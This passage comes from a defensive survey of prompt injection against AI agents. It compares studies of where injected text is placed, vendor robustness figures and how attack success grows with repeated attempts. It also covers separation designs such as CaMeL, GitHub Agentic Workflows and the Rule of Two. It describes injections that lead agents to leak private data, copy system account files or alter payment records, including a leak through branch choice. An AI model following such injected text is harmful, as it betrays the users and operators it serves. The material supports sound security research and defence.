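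An email assistant therefore needs to record the author of each passage separately from the account that sent the message. It could treat quoted and forwarded text as an outsider's unless it finds the original in the user's mailbox. For example, a quoted reply that the user supposedly wrote should also be in the user's sent mail. This check wouldn't help with a forwarded conversation between other people, because the user may never have received the originals. Some agent designs keep these author labels through every later step, so a summary of a stranger's email still counts as partly the stranger's text.

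As with Alibaba Cloud's messages, knowing who wrote an email doesn't establish what that person may ask for. A supplier has no authority to make a customer's agent change the payment records. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, and Trent recommends confirming them by phone. An employee who checks only the email thread may be relying on a conversation that the fraudster wrote.

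## Tests that change where the injected text comes from

Most tests of prompt injection vary the wording of an attack. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the wording the same and varies where AI agents come across it, testing 36 places that include code files, calendar entries, hotel reviews and team chats.

### The same text in 36 places

The researchers built three test environments, for coding, everyday tools such as email and banking, and office workflows. Each had ten tasks. There were 24 attack goals in all, from listing the files on a machine to transferring money. Most tasks combined several smaller ones, which gave the agent a reason to visit many places. Ordinary software checked whether each attack achieved its goal.

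An agent can't follow text it never reads, so Guo and colleagues counted only the runs in which the agent had read the injection. For an injection at place *ℓ*, their attack success rate is

Pr(attack succeeds | agent read the injection, *ℓ*)

On average, GPT-5.4 followed the injected text 2.6 times as often when it was in two documentation files, a README and a to-do list, as when it was in code or data files. For comparison, the researchers also put the text in two places that normally carry instructions, the end of the user's request and a tool's description. The table shows GPT-5.4's success rates for four of the seven coding goals.

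| Where the text was | List every file | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Write biased selection code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of the user's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

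The 2.6 figure depends almost entirely on the first two goals. Across the other five, the simple average is about 2% for the documentation files and 3% for the code and data files. GPT-5.4 wrote the biased code more often when the request was in a code file than when it was in documentation. The agent's trust in each place seems to vary with the request, possibly because a README might plausibly contain a request to list a project's files, but no project file would normally contain a request for a copy of the system's accounts.

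The test may also have made documentation look more important than usual. Every coding task began by telling the agent to skim the relevant files, including any documentation. The README and to-do list were at the top level of the project, while the code and data files were in separate folders.

In the office environment, GPT-5.4 was most susceptible to injections in pull request comments and Slack messages. An attempt to spread a phishing notice succeeded in 23% of runs from a pull request comment, 17% from a Slack message, 9% from a wiki page and none from a Jira ticket. To check whether reading order explained such differences, the researchers ran one task in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The success rate ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on when the agent read the injected text, and from 1.4% to 6.9% depending on which place contained it. The confidence intervals overlap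 in both cases, so the differences between office tools are much less certain than those between coding files.

The older GPT-4o, tested only with everyday tools, followed 55% to 64% of injections in web pages and reviews but 19% to 36% of those in emails. Anyone can write a web page or a review, so this difference has little to do with the writer's authority.

Other agents had other weak points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to injections in shared documents and calendar entries than in web pages. In the coding tasks, it opened the README and to-do list in under 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files, so attacks through the documentation would have succeeded in under 5% of runs even if it had followed every injection it found there. A real deployment's exposure depends on how often the agent reads a source as well as how it responds to injections there.

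Differences between models were even larger. In the coding environment, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% of the injections it read, GPT-5.4 followed 12.2%, GPT-5.6 followed 0.6% and Claude Opus 5 followed none. GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models stayed at or below 2.6% in every environment. These newer models followed too few injections to tell whether the location of the injected text also affects them.

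The injection's position within the text had a smaller effect. Injections at the end worked best in all three environments, but the difference was clear only for GPT-4o, where the success rate was 51.2% at the end and 39.5% at the start. Wanjura and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores for long papers when the injection was at the beginning or in the middle, so the advantage of the end position is not general.

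When an injection failed, the agent usually ignored it without comment. In the everyday-tools environment, GPT-5.4 explicitly flagged or rejected only a third of the failed injections, and GPT-4o fewer than 1%. An operator who watches for refusals would miss most failed attempts, and an attacker could keep trying without drawing attention.

### How much other text the agent reads

The same experiment provides some evidence about the effect of share of input. Among the 15 files that were originally part of the coding projects, injections tended to succeed less often in longer files, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (Spearman's ρ = −0.34, *p* = 0.22). With only 15 files, the correlation would have to reach about −0.52 to be significant, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect.

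File length is also a poor substitute for the injected text's share of the input, because an agent reads many files in one run. If it reads ten files of 1,000 words each, and one contains an extra 100 words of injected text, the injection makes up about 1.0% of what the agent reads. Doubling the length of that file reduces the share only to 0.9%.

Task length probably changes the share more. In the coding environment, the average attack success rate was 23.8% when the agent had one small task, 12.2% when it had two or three, and 10.7% when it had four or five. An agent with more tasks reads more text, so the drop fits the idea that a smaller share makes an attack harder. However, the user's request also gets longer and gives the agent more work, and either change could explain the drop. In LongPIBench, by contrast, a longer paper made injections more successful.

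The location of the text had a larger effect than either of these. GPT-5.4 listed the files in 86% of runs when the instruction was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file, though the instruction was the same length in both.

### In the source document or in the prompt

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested injections against models asked to turn a supplier's paperwork into a formal record. They used six kinds of industrial document, including chemical safety sheets, supplier offers and shipping manifests. They hid the injection at a random point in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Across five models, the injection succeeded in 57.0% of attempts when it was in the document and 73.2% when it was in the prompt.

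This agrees with the high success rates that Guo and colleagues found for text in the user's request, but the comparison changes two things at once. Text at the end of the prompt comes through a more trusted channel and is probably the last thing the model reads. For GPT-4o, which both studies used, Guo and colleagues found that success rates differed by almost 12 percentage points between injections at the start and end of a text in the same place. Position could therefore account for a good part of the 16-point gap.

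The averages are also a poor guide to the strongest models. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, gave in to 84% to 90% of the injections. GPT-4o gave in to 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model to 10.7%. (The paper calls it Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another.)

The type of attack also mattered. The most successful injections were false corrections to facts in the document. These worked on Claude in 45% of trials and on GPT-4o in all of them, whereas instructions to abandon the task for another never worked on Claude. The researchers detected success by searching the output for telltale words, so they may have counted as successes some cases in which a model quoted an injection to warn about it.

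Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like a normal request. Corrections are also hard for a model to judge, because a supplier might really have corrected a figure. A supplier who writes the whole safety sheet doesn't need an injection, since they could put the false figure in the sheet from the start. The researchers recommend comparing the document with other sources, which would help in both cases.

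### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train models to treat sources differently. The usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts the model developer's rules first, then the operator's system prompt, then the user's requests, and finally tool results and retrieved documents. The model may use the information in tool results and documents, but it is not supposed to follow instructions in them.

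OpenAI researchers described one way to train this in 2024. They created examples in which a lower-ranked source gave an instruction, and trained the model to follow it if it was compatible with the higher-ranked instructions and otherwise to respond as though it had never seen it. They treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as a conflict. This amounts to the broad definition of injection, which doesn't suit an agent whose user wants it to follow a recipe or set up a project from its README.

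The training makes a model less likely to obey a low-ranked source but can't guarantee it won't. The labels and the text still reach the model in one stream, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

The ranking also depends on the surrounding software to label each source correctly. The Codex issue labeller copies a stranger's issue into its prompt, so the stranger's words get the same rank as the maintainers' instructions. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this could make a large difference, at least for GPT-5.4. The model copied the system's account file in every run when the injected text was in the user's request, but in only 17% of runs when it was in the README. That supports the advice to let an agent fetch an issue with a tool, although Daelman's attacks also worked on agents that did so.

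A ranking of channels doesn't distinguish between people who use the same channel. A coding agent receives a maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment as tool results, unless the software labels each comment with its author. The ranking also doesn't help much against false statements, because the model is supposed to use the facts in a document even when it ignores the document's instructions.

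Some operators connect tools made by other companies, and the tool's maker usually writes its description. In the coding tests, injections in a tool's description were about as effective as injections in the user's own request. An operator who connects an outside tool may therefore be giving its maker much more influence over the agent than someone who writes an issue or a web page would have.

### Direct and indirect attacks on OpenAI's models

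OpenAI publishes separate results for direct and indirect attacks. Its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Across all three, 2.94% to 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's scores of 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, which imply that 0.01% and 2.87% of attacks succeeded. If OpenAI used the same tests for both generations, its models' resistance to indirect attacks has improved little.

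These results seem to contradict the experiments in which text in the prompt was the most effective. The likely explanation is that the two kinds of test present the model with different conflicts. In a direct attack on the instruction hierarchy, a user asks for something that a higher-ranked source has forbidden, and the model has been trained to follow the higher-ranked source. When Guo and colleagues added their text to the user's request, nothing in the prompt showed that someone else had written it, so the user appeared to be asking for two things.

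OpenAI's low rate for direct attacks may also depend on how long the attacker keeps going. VentureBeat described an independent test of the older GPT-5.2 in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the testers continued the conversation over several turns. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around a model's own rules, so the test is only loosely comparable with one for injection, but a customer talking to a chatbot can be just as persistent.

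### Anthropic's results by environment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers only indirect attacks, because it defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. One of its tests is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which came from a competition and had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

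Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, some of which may have included safeguards. If anything, this would have put Claude at a disadvantage. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

The attacks in that test are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker revises an attack after seeing it fail. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. To test coding and computer use (operating a screen as a person would), Anthropic used Shade, a tool from Gray Swan. VentureBeat explains that Shade's attacking model learns from its failures. Anthropic built its own test for browser use.

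The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. The safeguards were probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used a stronger setting, auto mode, which also blocks potentially dangerous actions.

| Environment | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
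|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the successes were distributed very differently. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, nearly a third of those tested. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, and every attempt failed in the other 13. An operator needs the rate per attempt to know the average risk of an attempt, and the number of scenarios with at least one success to know how many of the tested situations an attacker could eventually exploit.

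The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the perfect score in the browser test that prompted it. The model achieved that score with safeguards in place. Without them, attackers broke 11 scenarios when given ten attempts at each. Even a result of 0 out of 129 is statistically consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

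### Why the number of attempts matters

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark had a 4.7% success rate against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. On the newer benchmark, single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, almost twice the measured 20.0%.

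The attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of a test's scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the rest has a 9.4% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 4.7%, as it was for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts, almost every weak scenario has been broken and the overall rate has levelled off at about 50%.

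The formula therefore overstates the danger for an average scenario. But an operator usually has only one deployment, and can't tell from an average whether that deployment resembles the weak scenarios or the strong ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. None succeeded in coding. The coding result alone would have suggested that the model was immune, and even the one-attempt rate for computer use greatly understates what a persistent attacker could do.

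On the coding test in the July card, attackers succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8, in 23 of 40 scenarios with extended thinking and 38 of 40 without it. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or the attacks may have improved. In either case, the earlier score of zero applied only to the attacks that Anthropic had at the time.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and become easier to detect with repeated attempts. This argument is reasonable for many private systems but much less so for a public issue labeller, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the workflow, as Khan did with Cline's.

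Attempts can also add up when each outsider gets only one. The one-attempt rate is a fair measure of a single job applicant's chance of success, but the employer's screening system faces a hundred attempts if a hundred applicants each try once.

### Why one model has many rates

GPT-5.6 appears in several of the tests, with very different results. Some researchers specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models they used, while others write only "GPT-5.6".

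| Test | Model | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Guo and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.6 | Injections followed, of those read | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's own test | Sol, Terra and Luna | Successful indirect attacks | 2.94–3.77% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Sol | Success on one attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Sol | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Replay of GitHub attacks | Luna | Full or partial compliance | 19% |
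| LongPIBench | GPT-5.6 | Verdicts and summaries the attacker wanted | 61% |

None of these figures is the model's true rate. Guo and colleagues used one fixed text for each goal, and many of the goals were plainly harmful, such as deleting a system file. Gray Swan used attacks that had already succeeded against several models. LongPIBench used requests that could pass as part of the model's task, such as giving a paper a high score. The two results for Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark differ more than sixfold, even though the model and the attacks are the same.

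Comparing two models is more informative when both are given the same test, but their ranking may still not hold in another environment. Claude Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 did better in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, where 0.93% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5.

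Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models, using long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its results give reason to suspect that some near-zero scores reflect easy tests.

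The most useful test for an operator would use the actual workflow and put the injected text wherever an outsider could write it. GitInject does this for GitHub, and it found different results for pull request descriptions and instruction files, which a single score for each model would have hidden.

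## Separating outside text from privileges: CaMeL, GitHub Agentic Workflows and the Rule of Two

Training can make a model less likely to follow an injection, but even a low success rate is a problem for an agent that reads strangers' text all day. Another approach is to accept that some injections will work and limit what they can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

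### From two models to CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes plans and can use tools, but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores the address under a variable name. The privileged model can then use that name to have the software send an email without seeing the address.

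An injection therefore can't change which actions the agent takes, but it can change their content. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection leads the quarantined model to quote private notes in a reply. The plan already included sending a reply, so the notes leak without any extra action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by recording where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a Python-like language. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks a security policy before every tool call.

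Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, an example that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use for designs of this type. CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a program that fetches today's calendar, has the quarantined model format it, and emails the result to John.
2. The interpreter fetches the calendar entries and records their source. Some may be invitations from outsiders.
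3. The quarantined model formats the entries, and the interpreter gives the formatted text the same source labels.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the text against the policy.

If a program computes a value *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, then *z* inherits the sources of both:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

An injection in an invitation can't add a second email, because the privileged model wrote the program before the assistant fetched the invitation. It also can't replace John's address, which came from the user. If the program had taken the address from an invitation instead, the address's label would have shown this, and the policy could have blocked the email. Hardy's compiler didn't record whose authority was behind a file name.

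The injection can still change the schedule John receives. Labels that track only data also miss a less obvious leak. Suppose a program takes one action if the quarantined model answers 1 and another if it answers 0. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an injection can make the answer match a private value, so the choice of action reveals the value even if neither action contains private text. To prevent this, the interpreter would also have to track which later steps depended on the answer.

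### What the protection costs

Researchers usually measure such defences with AgentDojo, the benchmark that wrongly predicted many of the GitHub attacks would fail. It gives an agent a task that requires several tool calls and puts an injection with a different goal in the data the agent reads. Its two main measures under attack are utility, the percentage of cases in which the agent completes the user's task, and attack success rate, the percentage in which it completes the attacker's (*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, 2025).

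An agent can have a low attack success rate because it isn't very capable. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed the attacker's task in 4.24% of cases and the user's task in only 24.85%.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping task performance comparable. A later benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026), also found very strong protection but a much larger loss of task performance. The table shows its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, in three of AgentDojo's environments.

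| Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|
| User tasks completed, no attack | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| User tasks completed, standard attacks | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Standard attacks that succeeded | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| AutoDojo's own attacks that succeeded | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Without attacks, CaMeL more than halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The gap was smaller under attack because the injections also disrupted the unprotected agent's work. Attacks are rare in most deployments, so the first row better shows how CaMeL affects everyday task completion.

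Part of the disagreement about how much CaMeL reduces utility may come from the test setup. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it, so it needs the result's format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the original CaMeL evaluation had to add the missing formats, and that its own tests needed them to achieve reasonable utility. The paper describes adding them as a modest, one-time job for developers. That seems fair for a company with a stable set of tools, but less so for an assistant whose users keep connecting new ones.

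*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences such as prompts and filters. Each task may require the model to write a program, rewrite it after errors, and call the quarantined model several times.

### Read-only agents on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows divides privileges between jobs instead of between models. A maintainer writes a file containing settings, such as when the agent runs and what kinds of changes it may request, followed by instructions in plain language. The system is already widely used. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) links 25,014 of these workflows, from 5,051 repositories, to more than 4.1 million runs.

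GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. Software checks whether the run may start and cleans up the text of the issue or comment that triggered it.
2. The agent works in an isolated container with read-only permissions and access to a limited list of websites. It can't change the repository, so it writes the changes it wants to a file.
3. A second AI agent, which also has no write permissions, inspects the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It either passes or blocks the requests.
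4. Separate jobs carry out the approved requests. Each job has only the permissions it needs, so the one that adds labels can't edit code.

The maintainer must declare the permitted kinds of change in advance. If a workflow declares only labels and comments, an injection can't make the workflow change code. The settings can also limit the number of changes. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft workflow that instructs the agent to post at most one comment and enforces the same limit in its settings. An injection might make the agent ignore the instruction, but the setting would still apply.

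The cleaning step stops outside text from notifying people, closing other issues or including links to untrusted sites, but it doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary English. The second agent is also exposed to outside text, because it reads the first agent's prompt and output. If an injection fooled both agents, the later jobs would still make only the kinds of change the maintainer had declared. The injection could therefore produce a misleading comment but not a direct change to the main code.

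The system also filters by author, as described in the census of GitHub issues. In private repositories, however, GitHub applies no filter by default and counts every item as approved. That makes sense if only employees can write there, but if a bot files customers' requests as issues, the customers' words count as approved too.

Even in public repositories, some agents have to read outsiders' text to be useful. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* describes an example agent that lowers the default filter to see issues from outside contributors. GitHub advises maintainers to review the output of agents that read everything before applying it.

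### The missing half of the filter

GitHub Next explains that the author filter is part of a broader method called information-flow control. Each agent and each item of data has two sets of labels. Secrecy labels, *S*, record which private sources the data came from, and integrity labels, *I*, record how far the system trusts it. An agent *a* may read an item *r* only if

*S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊇ *I*(*a*)

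In other words, the agent must have clearance for the item's private sources, and the item must be at least as trusted as the agent requires. For writing, both conditions are reversed:

*S*(*r*) ⊇ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*)

An agent with access to a private repository therefore can't write to a public page, because the page lacks the private repository's secrecy label.

GitHub Next says GitHub Agentic Workflows uses integrity labels to filter what agents read, but records secrecy labels without enforcing them. It therefore can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration of this problem that the security company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment.

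The harm came from combining wide read access with the ability to post comments, which the maintainer had declared as a permitted output. The agent didn't need permission to write to any repository's code. The write rule would have blocked the comment if GitHub had enforced it. Until GitHub does, the simplest remedy is to limit each workflow's credentials to the repository it serves.

### What maintainers put in their workflow files

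In September 2026, Khelifi and colleagues published a study of 1,248 workflow files from 276 repositories. They classified the written instructions in a sample of 288 files and found that 9.4% addressed prompt injection. One of these files told the agent to treat issues and comments as untrusted and never to follow arbitrary instructions in them. Another 13.9% addressed isolation, for example by telling the agent to use only read-only commands.

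The researchers classified only the workflows' instructions, not the settings where maintainers control permissions, tools and outputs, so these percentages don't show how many projects are protected. A workflow that never mentions prompt injection still has GitHub's read-only default, and may well be safer than one that warns against prompt injection but has a powerful credential.

The study does give some indirect evidence about the settings. In the median project, 74.5% of maintenance changes touched the settings and 50% touched the instructions, with some touching both. Maintainers evidently keep adjusting the settings after the initial setup, and any of those edits could widen the agent's access. The researchers found 365 projects with at least 10 stars that used the system, and 108 of them had at least one workflow whose source file was in another repository. An update to that file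 could change what an agent may do without the project's maintainers deciding on the change. Khelifi and colleagues advise maintainers to review such files as they would any other outside software.

### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler way to decide whether an agent needs supervision. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of these properties:

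- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a person should approve its actions. Alternatively, the developer could remove one property, for example by letting the assistant draft replies but not send them.

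In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers attacks that his own "lethal trifecta" leaves out. The trifecta describes how an attacker can steal data, but an injection can also make an agent delete or alter something without sending any data out.

Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and state change as safe if the agent had no sensitive access. Willison objected that this combination can still cause harm, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. For example, an agent that edits a public documentation page needs no private data to add code that attacks the page's visitors.

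Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. A widely visited documentation page would presumably count, so the agent in this example would have all three properties. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers must first work out which systems are sensitive. Cline's maintainers could easily have got this wrong, because their workflow file didn't mention the shared cache.

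An agent with untrusted input and sensitive access can also cause harm without changing anything itself. The email assistant in Barracuda's example only had to write a summary with instructions for an employee to change a supplier's payment details. The Rule of Two is a good way to spot the most dangerous designs, but an agent that follows it isn't necessarily safe.

### Choosing a design for triage, chatbots and email

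Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that give up some flexibility in return for stronger protection.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Select the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of those actions |
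| Map-reduce | A separate model run handles each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model never sees outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Change the values the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
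| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes the final answer | Influence the earlier steps |

For triage, map-reduce is usually the best fit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant with a similar job, though none of their ten case studies is a ticket sorter. The assistant gives each file to a separate model, which must choose from predetermined categories. A malicious file can then cause its own misclassification but can't affect any other file.

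With a customer service chatbot, the person making the request may also be the attacker. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers little protection in this case. For chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend an action selector, which limits the model to a fixed set of actions, such as offering a link to the customer's last order or directing them to the password settings. Ordinary software still has to check whose order it is, and the chatbot will turn away reasonable requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

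Context minimisation allows more natural answers. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and includes an injection demanding a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. Software then removes the customer's message, including the injection, and the model writes its answer from the query and its results. The injection could still have influenced the query, so the software should limit which queries the model can make.

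Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute for email assistants. The user of an email assistant has little reason to attack it, so the assistant can safely base its plan on their request. If a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan can fix the steps before the assistant reads any mail: find the collaborators, write the message and send it. But the plan can't list the recipients in advance, and an injection might influence who counts as a collaborator, so CaMeL's labels are a useful addition.

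### A ticket sorter with five labels

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer tickets using only five labels: *billing*, *delivery*, *returns*, *technical* and *other*. The company's instructions are short, so the ticket makes up most of the model's input.

The model receives one ticket at a time, with no tools, credentials or customer records. It returns a label *y*. Separate software takes the ticket's number from the company's own system and applies the label only if

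*y* ∈ {billing, delivery, returns, technical, other}

If the model returns anything else, the software sends the ticket to a person.

If the ticket contains an injection and the model follows it completely, the customer can choose any of the five labels for their own ticket, but can't make the model send a message, reveal another customer's record or relabel someone else's ticket. However often injections succeed, the worst outcome is a wrong label, which delays the customer's own request and wastes a little staff time.

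Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted output after scanning GitHub workflows. A choice of one of five labels can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information, which is far too little to hold a private message or a password. A free-form reply could contain either if the model had access to it.

The company could lose this protection through small changes elsewhere. If it put 20 tickets in each run to save money, an injection in one could change the labels of the other 19. If it added an *approved* label that triggered a refund, the model's choice of label would determine whether a refund was paid. Labels can also have such effects on GitHub, where a maintainer can use one to let an outsider's issue through the author filter, so a labelling agent shouldn't be able to add that label.

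The ticket still contains the injection after the model has labelled it. If the billing team uses an agent with access to customer accounts, that agent needs its own protection. It can safely use the label because the company wrote all five possible values, but the customer wrote the text below the label.

### What a separate reader can get wrong

A summary can't be limited to five values. In a dual LLM design, an injection can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the system will deliver as planned. The planning model can't correct the summary because it never sees the original text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a drafted email might contain a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

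Using a quarantined model that resists injections would help, but resistance can also make a model ignore text it should process. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models text containing an injected question that belonged in the correct output. A model translating a document, for example, should translate the question without answering it. An undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered the question in 52.2% of cases and ignored the injected text in 3.5%. A version trained to resist injections answered it in 0.7% of cases but ignored the injected text in 29.0%. The paper tested models rather than separation designs, but a quarantined model could make either mistake.

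Separating outside text from privileges also doesn't fully protect an agent's verdict on that text. For résumé screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having a separate model reduce each résumé to fixed fields, such as years of experience. This prevents an applicant from telling the model that compares candidates to reject the others. But an applicant can still get the separate model to record too many years of experience, or lie in the résumé.

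This approach works better when many people each contribute a small part of the evidence. Suppose a shop has 100 reviews of a toaster, and a separate model decides whether each review calls it easy to use. If ordinary software then counts the answers, one injected review can change the result by only one percentage point. If a single model reads all 100 reviews together, one injection could change the whole recommendation. Separating the reviews limits each reviewer's influence to their share of the evidence, but it can't limit the influence of a research paper's authors, because they wrote all of it.

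### When the next step depends on outside text

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message with whatever information the sender is requesting. The assistant can plan to read the message, search the mailbox, write a reply and send it, in that order, but the sender decides what it searches for. If the sender asks for confidential sales figures, the assistant can leak them while still following its plan.

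A policy could limit the reply to information the sender is already allowed to see. This would prevent the leak but also block many legitimate replies, since people often write to ask for information they don't have access to. In those cases, someone with authority has to decide whether to share it.

Coding agents face the same difficulty more often. An agent fixing a failed test has to read the error before it can decide what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could convert outside code and documentation into a strict description of the available functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove an injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

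In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve more of the agent's flexibility. Their main agent gives each tool call to a worker agent, which reads the result separately and returns only values in a fixed format. The main agent can then use those values to choose its next step. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded. Without attacks, the agent completed 64.36% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent. Most of the protection came from the separation, which reduced attack success to 2.19% without the system's other checks.

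The researchers also found that, on four-step tasks without a defence, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first step, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. They attribute the higher success of early injections to the text staying in the agent's input, where it can influence every later decision. A simpler reason may also be that a late injection leaves the agent fewer steps in which to carry it out.

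This flexibility makes AGENTSYS's protection less certain than CaMeL's. A returned value can still influence which tool the main agent uses next, whereas a fixed CaMeL program prevents an injection from adding any new call. For an agent that can move money, the stricter design is probably better, even though the agent will complete fewer tasks. A small rate of successful injections is more acceptable for an agent that proposes code for a person to review.

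### Human approval and fatigue

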